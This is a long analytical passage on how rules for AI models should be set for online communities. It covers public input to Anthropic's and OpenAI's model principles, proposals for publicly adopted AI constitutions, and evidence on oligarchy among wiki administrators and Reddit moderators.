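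In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Anthropic wrote that it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but it did not mention a sample of the public in its announcement. The new format would also make the 2023 method hard to repeat. Organisers can compile a list from the most popular one-line statements, but someone has to draft a long argument and defend it as a whole.

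Anthropic has consulted more widely in other ways. In December 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask its own users about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports answers from 159 countries in 70 languages, but all the respondents already used Claude and chose to take part. In 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described meetings with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these conversations "might inform" the constitution, but that wording does not commit it to using them.

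Sherry Arnstein, writing about American city planning in 1969, called it tokenism when officials consult citizens but remain free to ignore their answers. Anthropic's public input has so far fit that description, since the company itself decided to use one principle out of 75. Such consultation can still be useful. Anthropic says the disability principle improved the model, and its staff had not included a similar one in the earlier list. But consultation gives the public little input legitimacy when the company can ignore the results, however well the organisers choose the sample.

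OpenAI funded a broader set of methods in 2023, when it gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. If so, a constitution based on a single week of voting may be out of date before the developer has finished training on it. Some of the change may have come from people answering carelessly about things they had never considered, which is a reason to give them more time to think as well as to ask them more often.

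The teams also had trouble reaching people with poor access to technology. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behaved. Including people from poorer countries did not always solve the problem. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, ran discussion groups online and in person, but speech-recognition software transcribed Tagalog and other Filipino languages poorly. A sample can match the population on every characteristic the organisers measure and still under-represent people whose speech is poorly transcribed.

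A team called Collective Dialogues had Americans deliberate on how an AI assistant should handle subjects such as vaccines. Each resulting guideline had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. In every session, a small group thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting overruled them. OpenAI set up a team to build public input into its models, and in 2025 the company surveyed members of the public about how its models should behave.

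### From national publics to communities

The Collective Intelligence Project hoped from the start that communities around the world would adapt the method to train models that suit their own cultures and needs (*CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*). Researchers have kept asking for something similar. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want users and communities to decide for themselves what an AI system should pursue.

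Blacksky, a social network built by and for Black people and connected to the larger network Bluesky, has come closest in some respects. Its guidelines came out of democratic assemblies of members, and Blacksky (2025) says they express the will of its community. Members also asked for private posts, which Bluesky's moderators would be unable to see. Before introducing them, Blacksky asked members whether a machine-learning system, a large group of peer moderators, or a combination of the two should moderate these posts. On Reddit, by contrast, moderators can decide whether Rules Hub enforces a rule. But Blacksky invited comments from everyone instead of drawing a sample, so people with time and strong opinions probably had more influence.

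A large group of volunteers is not necessarily a representative sample. Bluesky's *Building Healthier Social Media* reports that more than 14,000 people commented on the company's draft guidelines in 2025. Many of them may have known a lot about the problems, but they may not have been representative of Bluesky's users. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a presidential poll and wrongly predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt.

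The Danish proposal *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) combines a sample with continuing work on the text. Any citizen could propose or challenge a principle in the constitution of a national AI model, and a committee of developers and citizens drawn by lot would decide. Where good-faith disagreement lasted and followed differences in people's social position, the constitution would include the minority's version alongside the main one. Under this rule, the American constitution would have kept the dispute over liberty and the common good instead of dropping it. Outsiders could also check whether the same group kept losing.

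So far Beltoft and colleagues have tested the committee only in a computer simulation. They gave half of its 50 seats to developers, whom they assumed to be honest, and drew the rest from 1,000 simulated citizens. The process held up when as many as 55% of the citizens were trying to pass harmful principles. But at that level, only about 14 of the 50 committee members would be hostile on average. Much of the protection comes from assuming that the developers are honest, which people may question in a real dispute between a developer and the public.

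Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a representative sample of an online community wrote rules that a model then enforced there. Such a trial would be harder to run than a national survey, because the gardening forum's 40,000 accounts include abandoned ones and second accounts, and the forum has no record of its members' ages or incomes. It is also unclear whom the sample should represent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions taking input either from representative samples of society or from the communities most affected, and these can give different answers. A sample of accounts would leave out people who read without joining and people the moderators have already banned.

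### Can a sample know and care enough?

Moderators can object that people drawn by lot know little about running a forum and have little to lose if they get it wrong. The American experiment does little to answer this objection, because participants saw no examples of how a principle would change a model's behaviour and could vote on each other's statements but not discuss them. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that discussion might have produced more considered views.

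There is good evidence that ordinary people learn when given the chance. *Considered Opinions* (2002), by Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell, describes a 1994 experiment on crime policy in Britain. About 300 people from a random sample spent a weekend in Manchester, where they read balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups and questioned experts and politicians. By the end, they answered more factual questions correctly and had less faith in prison as a way to reduce crime. But most of those invited did not come, so even this sample was partly self-selected.

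Moderators could explain much of what they know to a random sample of readers. On AskHistorians, the sample might at first object to the removal of short, correct answers. A moderator could explain the reason in five minutes. The readers might then agree, but moderators ought to know if they still prefer quick answers.

The complaint about stake is partly right. A sample of the forum's members would have to live with a bad rule about mushrooms, unlike a sample of the general public, which would have little to lose. But some members would have much more at stake than others, and it may be unfair to give a casual reader the same chance of a seat as someone who has answered questions for nine years. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that takes up Gabriel's argument, holds that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A forum could reserve some seats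 for regular contributors or give them better odds in the draw. Someone would have to decide how much nine years of answers should count, and the regulars should not make that decision alone.

Having a large stake in a rule can also make people worse judges of it. Courts keep a defendant's relatives off the jury even though they care a great deal about the verdict. Similarly, a moderator who has fought the same troublemaker for years may write the harassment rule with that person in mind.

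Deliberation is less good at revealing problems that appear only after a rule is in force. The 60 gardeners might write a sensible mushroom rule on Sunday and go home, and on Tuesday the model might delete a question about growing oyster mushrooms from a kit. Somebody has to fix the wording that evening. If the moderators do it, they need to be able to change the text without changing what the sample decided, and members need to be able to check that they have done so. The forum could also call the 60 back every few months to review what the model has removed, which would take more of their time but let them learn from their mistakes.

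## The case for a developer or public institution having the last word

Even if the 60 gardeners drawn by lot write a mushroom rule that every member accepts, the rule can hurt someone outside the forum. A stranger might arrive from a search engine, read that a pale mushroom is safe, and eat it. Some members may need protection too. If most gardeners would rather not hear gay members mention their partners, both a vote and a representative sample will reflect that. Supporters of the third position conclude that communities should either give advice or write rules within limits set by someone else. Some would have the company that develops the model set those limits, and others would leave them to a public body such as a legislature or regulator.

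### Why the developer might decide

A company whose model reads posts from many forums could notice manipulation that a moderator of one forum would miss. If the makers of a useless pesticide planted two or three friendly posts in each of 300 gardening forums, no single moderator would have much reason to worry, but the company could see the pattern. The company is also easier to hold responsible. It trained the model, can change or withdraw it, and has money to compensate an injured reader, while a volunteer who wrote a forum rule can do little to help.

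A developer that keeps the final decision can still ask for advice. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI to compare the public's views with its Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

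The participants, who did not read the Spec, each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions, and its GPT-4o model supplied the fourth. Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer.

OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

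The 80% agreement rate is encouraging for OpenAI but hard to interpret. If the company counted agreement pair by pair, random guessing would have scored 50%. The ranking model had also learned from data about human preferences before it applied the Spec, which may partly explain why its rankings matched people's. The disagreements were on subjects that forum members often argue about, where giving a developer the last word would make the most difference.

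### From rankings to rules

Ranking one answer about astrology above another does not specify what rule a model should follow. OpenAI tried two ways of deriving a rule from such rankings.

In the first method, which was automatic, a reasoning model examined cases where participants disagreed with the ranking model, which applied the Spec. For example, participants might prefer an answer explaining why astrology fails scientific tests, while the ranking model preferred a more deferential one. The reasoning model used these cases and people's written reasons to propose new wording for the Spec. The ranking model then ranked the answers again under the new wording, and OpenAI kept proposals that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported each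 change, contradicted it or had no bearing on it.

The researcher noticed things that the automatic method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the automatic method can process the reasons of a million people, which no researcher could read. Its weakness is that one model writes a rule for another model to use, so a wording may succeed because of a quirk in the second model. OpenAI warns that a different ranking model could produce different results.

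OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they were impractical. Its reviewers considered questions that participants could not judge from four answers on a screen, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass political persuasion. A message tailored to one voter can look helpful, and becomes worrying only when a campaign produces them in large numbers. Participants had also judged erotica without having to consider children's safety. OpenAI said that the higher a rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy, the less likely it would be to adopt a change to it.

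These are good reasons for a review, but none of them explains why OpenAI did not ask the participants to approve the final proposals. The company acknowledges that it may have misread their intentions as a result, and that such a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough. Showing the same people a short list of proposed sentences would have been easy compared with the rest of the study. Without that step, someone who disliked one preachy answer had no chance to object to the general rule that OpenAI drew from it.

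Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) have since released *CoVal*, a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts, which lets outsiders examine what the participants wanted. Participants rated prepared criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own, which nobody else rated. The full version includes contradictory criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, it has both a request to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and a request for relevant Islamic context. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt and omits both requests.

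To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, some of them new to the study, rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores put about 75% of the pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd did. The core version, which leaves out the criteria that lost out, did about as well as the full one. But a test of average agreement can hardly detect the loss of a minority's views, which is a reason to distrust it as a guide to fairness. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

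### What OpenAI fixes and what it leaves to others

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version organised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. Businesses that build products on the model, which OpenAI calls developers, direct it within those boundaries, and users direct it within the limits that OpenAI and developers set. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), most of the rules are still defaults that developers and users can change.

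In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new spec with the previous version and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. The October 2025 version set out that order in five levels (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Who writes instructions at this level | Who can set them aside |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the Spec |
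| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | OpenAI |
| Developer | The business using the model, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; the business can change the defaults |
| User | The person using the model, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI and the business; the person can change the defaults by saying so |
| Guideline | OpenAI | The business or the person, even by implication |

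No user can override the root rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which mostly forbid the model to contribute to catastrophes, physical harm or lawbreaking. Subject to these rules, OpenAI wrote, the Spec "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to the levels of authority below them. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing.

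None of the five levels belongs to a community. If the gardening forum's platform bought its model from OpenAI, the platform would have the authority of a business, and the moderators' mushroom rule would count only because the platform had passed it on. The forum would still have plenty of freedom in practice, since few gardening rules involve anything covered at the root level.

A bloc would have the same freedom. The root rules would stop the model from helping a member poison a neighbour, but they do not address the 45 seed company employees who ban recommendations of their competitors. OpenAI mostly relies on the market for such cases, expecting businesses that impose overly restrictive rules on their users to be less competitive. This is the same argument as saying that unhappy members can leave, and it is just as weak where leaving is hard.

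### A constitution adopted in public

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that a company cannot acquire the right to make these decisions by making them carefully. Abiri gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions and publishes its reasons. Such a board can make moderation less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify Meta setting the rules for so much of the world's conversation, because no political community gave Meta that job. Similarly, people may find a well-behaved model's answers useful and still object to who chose its principles.

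Under Abiri's alternative, public constitutional AI, a public institution would adopt the constitution through a procedure that people already recognise as a way of making law, and the company would no longer write it. The constitution could be a statute or regulation for a model that a government uses, and an industry code supervised by a regulator for a private company's model. Representative groups of citizens could deliberate on the draft, and the institution would have to adopt their recommendations or justify departing from them.

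The institution would publish the constitution with its reasons, explain how it traded values against each other, and state who could make exceptions. People could petition for changes and receive an answer, and the institution would review the text at set intervals. Abiri would apply this process only to systems with a real effect on speech, opportunities or legal outcomes. The principles of a model that moderates thousands of forums would probably qualify, unlike the gardeners' mushroom rule. Local rules could then supplement a shared public text.

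Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe power is being exercised rightfully, which is weaker than having good reason to accept it. The difference matters because institutions can easily produce the belief. Abiri cites a study of Chinese respondents by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which giving a policy legal form made people see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes rules and holds consultations that constrain nobody. The duty to respond to citizens' recommendations is meant to prevent this, but an institution can reply to recommendations and still ignore them.

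The Danish proposal for a living constitution, which Beltoft and colleagues published in November 2026, is more specific about disagreement. It would have the joint committee of developers and citizens label each provision settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is settled if deliberation produced agreement, and commitments based on human rights count as settled from the start. A provision can be contested only if the disagreement is about values rather than facts, and it then keeps a minority version beside the main one. The committee can leave a provision underdetermined, for instance where two countries' laws conflict, so that whoever deploys the model works out the answer in context.

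The same committee would draft both the majority's and the minority's versions, because a separate body might weaken the minority's version by writing it badly. Anyone claiming that a provision is contested would have to prove it, which should stop the committee from using the label to avoid hard decisions.

A central body may also be slow. In the simulation, the committee could consider 20 items a round, and after 100 rounds an average of 465 were still waiting, even when every participant was honest. When malicious citizens flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, it recognised only 46% of the genuine claims, compared with 83% when those citizens tried to pass harmful provisions instead. A public committee this slow would have to leave most of the wording of forums' rules to the people in each forum.

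OpenAI already has the last word on its models' rules and trains the models to follow its Spec, although it says they do not yet fully do so. Giving a public institution the last word is still mostly a proposal. No government appears to have adopted Abiri's design for a language model. Beltoft and colleagues offer starting points for a Danish text but have not yet trained a model on a constitution written this way. The European Union has gone part of the way with a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted under the European Commission's supervision in 2025. It covers transparency, copyright and safety, and leaves companies to decide most of what their models will say.

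### Does capture move upward?

A company or a government is also a small group with its own interests. Giving it the last word to stop a few moderators from turning the rules to their advantage may only move the capture to a higher level, where it affects thousands of communities at once.

OpenAI's own account gives this objection some support. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and people from across the company's departments approve the final text. Outsiders can comment but have no vote. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate", which the 2025 version explains as protecting it from legal and reputational harm. A company can protect its reputation by writing rules that most people want, so this goal does not amount to capture. But if a lawful subject embarrasses the company and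 matters a great deal to a small forum, the people who approve the rules have a reason to side with the company.

Governments have their own aims too. Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the government there already has the last word on what a chatbot may say. Democratic governments are open to pressure from the companies they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation designed for their own benefit. AI developers would likewise have a strong reason to lobby whoever wrote a public constitution.

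In the Danish simulation, Beltoft and colleagues varied the developers' share of committee seats while at least three-quarters of the citizens were malicious. When developers held a quarter of the seats, practically everything the committee adopted in a typical run was harmful. With half the seats, about 58% was harmless, and with three-quarters, practically all of it was. But the simulation assumes that developers are always honest. If they were malicious, three-quarters of the seats would let them pass whatever they liked over honest citizens' objections. Beltoft and colleagues accept that so many developer seats would reduce citizens' real power.

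Defenders of the developer's last word reply that the law holds companies to account. Beltoft and colleagues call commercial developers "fully accountable nowhere", but this is an exaggeration, because countries do apply their laws to foreign companies. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. However, the law deals with injuries much better than with unfair rules. Someone who eats a death cap on a chatbot's advice may have a case. A gardener whose posts are removed under a rule that favours one seed company will usually have none in the United States, where Section 230 protects platforms that remove posts. Companies will therefore tend to forbid too much, because they can be sued for what they allow but seldom for what they forbid.

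Courts can also restrain governments, and sometimes prevent a public institution from having the last word at all. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to show are expression protected by the First Amendment. Courts have not settled how far this extends to language models, but an American legislature that dictated a chatbot's principles on lawful speech would face a serious legal challenge.

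Publicity is a better reply than it may seem. OpenAI publishes each version of the Spec, so Mowshowitz could list the changes within five days of the October 2026 update. The list showed that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level down to the user level and had cut some of the guidance on kindness and loving humanity. OpenAI had described those cuts as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz did not regard them as a matter of style. Members of a forum whose moderators edit the rules quietly may never get such a list. But OpenAI had no obligation to answer the criticism or reverse the changes. The published text also covers only intended behaviour, so readers cannot tell from it what the company did in training.

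Elections let people remove rule-makers, which publicity does not. This applies only to public institutions, since nobody votes for OpenAI's staff. Elections can change rules quickly. Abiri mentions a 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office that required federal agencies to consult the public about AI uses affecting people's rights. A new administration replaced it in April 2025 with one that put more emphasis on speeding up adoption. But few people can have had that memorandum in mind when they voted for president, and a Kenyan who uses an American model had no vote at all. A Danish constitution for a Danish model would largely avoid the problem of users who can't vote. If a national majority shares the gardeners' dislike of gay members, an election will not help those members, who would have to rely on the courts.

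All of these checks work better when the authority at the top can only forbid a short, published list of things. Capturing such an authority brings less power than capturing one that can write every rule, and outsiders can more easily notice when it exceeds its powers. It could still strike down a rule against mentioning same-sex partners, or one that endangers strangers, but it could not overturn the ban on recommending rival seed companies, which is lawful and injures nobody. Undoing that ban would require somebody to investigate how the forum adopted it, with the power to reopen the vote or, as Reddit has sometimes done, remove the moderators.

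## Whether active members' rules diverge from what others want

Defenders of rule-making by active members can admit that few people take part, because they claim that those few represent the rest well enough. If the 60 gardeners who voted on the mushroom rule want roughly what the other 39,940 members want, it hardly matters who voted. Critics reply that people who will spend an evening arguing about forum rules are unusual to begin with, and that holding power over a community makes them more so. Researchers could settle this for a given forum by asking its members, but they have seldom managed to. Most of the evidence comes instead from traces of members' activity, such as edits, deletions and complaints.

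### The iron law of oligarchy

The critics' main theory comes from Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist who had been active in socialist politics. In *Political Parties* (1911), he asked why a handful of permanent leaders ran parties that preached equality. Thousands of members can't meet whenever something needs deciding, so they leave it to officials. The officials get good at the job, and they control the money and the party newspaper. Before long they are hard to replace, and most members are too busy or too grateful to try. Michels thought such leaders also come to want different things from the members. An official whose salary and standing depend on the party will avoid anything that endangers it, even the risks that members joined the party to take. Michels called this tendency towards rule by a few the iron law of oligarchy.

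Capture requires both parts of the theory. A forum whose founders kept control for twenty years and did what everybody wanted would support only the part about control. The law also has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two organised parties regularly replaced each other in office through elections.

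### A test on 683 wikis

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the law on wikis, websites that visitors can edit. They used the complete editing records of wikis about games, television series and much else on Wikia, now called Fandom. From 76,473 wikis they took the 1% with the most contributors and discarded those with damaged records, which left 683. The median wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators, who, like Wikipedia's, can block users and delete or lock pages. A wiki can have any number of administrators at no cost, so the founders had no technical reason to keep the job to themselves.

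Shaw and Hill made three predictions about what happens as a wiki gains registered contributors, and checked them week by week.

| Prediction as the wiki grows | What Shaw and Hill counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes less likely to add administrators | Weeks in which a wiki gained a new administrator | Odds 19% lower when registered contributors multiply by about 2.7 |
| Administrators do more of the work on policy pages | Administrators' edits to those pages, allowing for all edits there | 0.025% more for each 1% more contributors |
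| Administrators undo more of experienced contributors' work | Reverts of those contributors' edits, allowing for how much they edited | 0.045% more for each 1% more contributors |

The estimate for new administrators compares wikis that had the same numbers of pages and administrators and were equally busy in a given week, but differed in how many people had ever contributed. Real wikis, though, tend to get busier as they grow, and busier wikis appointed more administrators. By the same estimates, if a wiki's contributors, pages and weekly activity all doubled while its administrators stayed the same, the odds of a new appointment would rise by about 10%. But with twice as many people hoping for promotion, each person's chances would fall by nearly half. On Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, new contributors kept arriving until 2010, yet nobody had become an administrator since late 2005.

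The effects on policy pages and reverts are tiny. When a wiki's contributors doubled, administrators made about 2% more edits to policy pages and 3% more reverts. Shaw and Hill describe increases of 3% and 5% for every 1% of growth, but the coefficients in their table amount to about a hundredth of that. The median wiki had recorded only 55 edits to policy pages in its whole history. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that the changes come to fractions of an edit per week, which members might never notice, although research on Wikipedia has found that even one revert can discourage an editor. They base their argument on the direction of the changes, which matched Michels' theory each time.

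Shaw and Hill used reverts to test whether administrators wanted different things from other people. An administrator reverts an edit by restoring the page to exactly what it was before. Shaw and Hill counted only reverts of experienced contributors, meaning people with at least five unreverted edits and no more than a quarter of their edits undone. This leaves out most vandals and spammers, but administrators have many harmless reasons to revert a good contributor. On a gardening wiki, an administrator might remove a new paragraph about blight from the page on tomatoes because the page on blight already covers the subject, and most contributors might have done the same. A wiki that has covered most of its subject will also attract more redundant edits, so reverts could rise with size even if administrators' aims never changed. And the count misses cases where an administrator rewrites a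 paragraph instead of removing it. A revert shows that two people disagreed about an edit, but not which of them the other members would have supported.

Shaw and Hill have fairly good evidence that early administrators keep their positions as a wiki grows, but much weaker evidence that they use those positions against other members.

### Who wrote Wikipedia's rules

Piotr Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009) gives a more favorable account of Wikipedia. It traces how the encyclopedia developed its verifiability policy, which requires published sources for what articles say, and identifies many factors that prevented or slowed the growth of oligarchy. Most Wikipedians were idealists who disliked the idea of a ruling group, and the software's public record of every edit made it harder to seize power quietly. Konieczny's 2017 study of the Arbitration Committee,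 the elected panel that settles disputes between editors, was more critical. It found that a few of the most active arbitrators made most of the decisions, and that their fellow volunteers on the panel had too little time to stop them.

Konieczny's findings and Shaw and Hill's are compatible. Konieczny followed one important policy on an enormous site, where a suspicious change attracts attention within hours. Shaw and Hill averaged over hundreds of much smaller wikis and noted that a few looked democratic. The history of one policy can prove that a community is able to resist Michels' law, but it is weak evidence of how often communities do. A small group took over Croatian Wikipedia, which runs on the same software as the site Konieczny studied.

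People who join Wikipedia today mostly inherit rules that others wrote. Hwang and Shaw (2022), in *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias*, studied 780 rule pages in the English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish editions up to the end of 2020. Editors created most of the rules early, generally in years two to six. In the Japanese edition, though, a quarter of the rules date from the first year, and at least 16 of those 29 began as translations from English. As the editions aged, editors changed the rules less often and in smaller ways, and did more of their arguing on separate talk pages. English Wikipedia grew from about 600,000 registered accounts at the end of 2005 to 46.5 million at the end of 2023. Many of those accounts have never made an edit, but most current editors must have arrived after the main decisions.

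Newcomers may be content with this, as people often leave a rule alone because it works. Some rules also had many contributors. Nearly 47,000 people had edited the English rule pages by 2020, though that figure includes people who only made minor corrections. The median rule common to all five editions had 234 contributors, counting those on its talk page, while the median rule found in only one edition had 53. This is a problem for defenders of community-level rules, because the rules most particular to one community, which should have drawn most on local knowledge, had the fewest people working on them.

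Wikipedia's policy page says the site's rules are "intended to reflect the consensus of the community". Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues (2026), in *Templates and sovereignty*, checked this claim by studying the banners at the top of rule pages, which tell readers whether a page is a policy, a guideline or only a proposal. An editor who adds a "policy" banner is claiming that the community has agreed to the rule. Jankowski and colleagues took 15 prominent rules, three each from the Arabic, Dutch, English, French and Spanish editions, and searched 8,040 edits for cases where someone set or disputed a rule's status. Across ten of the 15 rules, only 32 people in total had done so. These editors usually edited the page or added a banner without a vote or a recorded discussion.

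More people took part in deciding other rules. On Spanish Wikipedia, 69 people voted on the status of the deletion rule and 38 on the rule about reliable sources. English Wikipedia's rule on reliable sources was the most contentious of the 15. A survey of 40 people about its status reached no decision, and the dispute ended soon after Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, changed the banner himself.

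Jankowski and colleagues conclude that small groups determined the consensus instead of reflecting it. This fits Wales's intervention better than it fits the cases that drew little challenge. Any editor could have challenged a banner in those cases, but hardly anyone did, perhaps because they agreed or perhaps because they never saw it. The editing record looks the same either way. A rule's status is also separate from its content. The English guideline on reliable sources got its banner in its first few months, but its text changed most between 2011 and 2020. Jankowski and colleagues chose prominent rules that carried banners, and they could not see deleted pages or off-site conversations, so their figure of ten out of 15 can't be generalized to Wikipedia as a whole. They do establish that a handful of people can declare a consensus and have the declaration stand for years.

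### How Reddit's members talk about their rules

A subreddit's moderators clearly control its rules, but it is harder to find out whether the other members mind. According to *Venire* (2024), moderator teams usually settle policy among themselves, though some ask members for their views or leave the decision to a head moderator.

Leibmann and colleagues made the largest attempt to find out. They collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 communities that produce about two-thirds of Reddit's content, and sorted the rules by 17 attributes, such as subject and phrasing. They then compared the rules with 3.8 million of people's posts and comments about how their communities were run, using software to classify each as positive or negative about the moderators.

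People spoke most favorably of moderators in communities with rules about who may take part, how to format and tag posts, and commercial activity. This mildly supports the case for moderators, though rules against advertising mostly bother advertisers. The data would also count a forum's ban on recommending rival seed companies as a rule on commercial activity.

These associations do not show that the rules made people happier. Competent moderators are likely both to write tidy formatting rules and to answer complaints politely, and members may be praising the politeness. A popular forum may need formatting rules because it gets so many posts. The improvement after a new rule is somewhat better evidence, since the comparison is between a community and its own past. But moderators often add a rule when something has gone wrong and complaints are at their worst, and the complaints would probably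 have died down without the rule. To rule this out, someone would have to introduce rules at random times or in randomly chosen communities.

The measure also depends on people who talk about moderators in public, on forums where the moderators can delete what they say. Members who have left or been banned are missing from later discussions, and so are members who keep their opinions to themselves. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed Reddit users about opinions they held but might not post. On a seven-point scale, they rated their likelihood of upvoting an opinion at 5.5 on average, and of posting one at 3.9. People whose opinions were out of step with the subreddit were more reluctant to post them where each moderator had more subscribers to look after, which runs against what critics often assume, that moderators silence minorities.

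*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) asked people to judge decisions made by contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. Whether they agreed with a decision affected their rating of its legitimacy more than anything else, including who had made it, and could shift that rating by about 7.4 points out of 20. If people on Reddit judge moderators the same way, their praise is little evidence that the process was fair but fairly strong evidence that they liked the results. That gives defenders of moderators a reason to take the praise at face value, though it comes only from users who speak up.

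*Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that people thought better of new moderators who had been active members before their appointment and stayed active afterwards. Defenders would expect this, because such moderators know the community. But the people discussing them are probably active members too, and may simply like having a fellow active member in charge.

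### Moderators compared with other members

Surveys can reach some members who never discuss moderation in public. *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) surveyed 2,769 people from 2,151 subreddits about nine values, including content quality, safety and democracy (defined as community input into moderators' decisions). Respondents rated the current state of each value in their subreddit, said whether there should be more or less of it, and ranked the nine by importance.

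Moderators thought their communities should be 56.7% less democratic than other members did, and considered democracy 23.6% less important. The larger figure compares answers on a three-point scale ("less", "about right" or "more"), so it doesn't measure how much of members' say moderators want to remove. Still, Michels would have expected a gap here, because the question concerns the moderators' own power.

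Many moderators prefer a hierarchy because they want to avoid chaos, and they can give respectable reasons for this view. *Governing for Free* (2022) points out that outsiders can join a vote on a public site, and that some voters will choose the worst option because it is funny. Some evidence also suggests that communities do well under one or a few strong moderators. Moderators who have dealt with prank votes may know something about democracy on Reddit that other members don't. But even if moderators are right that votes go badly, they may still want fewer votes than other members do.

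On other subjects, members may have no common view for moderators to represent. Weld and colleagues found 47.4% more disagreement within communities about safety than about the other values. A harassment rule is therefore bound to be too strict for some members and too lax for others, whoever writes it. The researchers also recruited volunteers for the survey through advertisements, private messages and a subreddit for survey-takers. It is hard to reach people who read a forum but never post that way, and these are the people active members are supposed to speak for.

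Political opinions are easier to compare, because people reveal them in what they write. In *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) estimated the politics of moderators and users, using a dataset of removed comments from 1.2 million users. Dataconomy (2024) reports that on a scale from 0 for a staunch Republican to 100 for a staunch Democrat, the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. On average, then, moderators lean slightly further left than users.

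Huang, Choi and Wan found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own. In an interview about the research (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*), Huang said that the bias appeared across more than a hundred subreddits and was not limited to one side. Users whose comments were removed later said less about politics in the same subreddit. If members who disagree with the moderators fall silent, a later vote or survey of active members will show more agreement than there was at the start, which could make moderators look more representative than they are.

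Not all moderators are more likely to remove comments they disagree with. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes an experiment in which people decided which political comments to remove. Participants whose identity was strongly "fused" with a political cause, meaning that they felt at one with it, removed almost 30% of the comments that conflicted with their views and about 16% of those that matched them. Participants with weak attachments removed about 20% of both. One strongly fused moderator may therefore harm a forum more than a team whose average opinion differs slightly from that of the members.

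These studies of removals concern how people apply rules, so having somebody else write the rules would not cure the bias.

### Unequal participation, unrepresentative views and rejected rules

When only a few people write a community's rules, the rules don't necessarily express the views of an unusual group, and even if they do, other members won't necessarily object, though critics often argue otherwise. The 60 gardeners who voted may be older and more opinionated than the rest, and still share the typical member's wish to prevent poisonings. They may have odd opinions about politics, or about how often a forum should hold votes, that have no bearing on mushrooms. Members can also reject a rule that a typical group wrote, if it is badly written.

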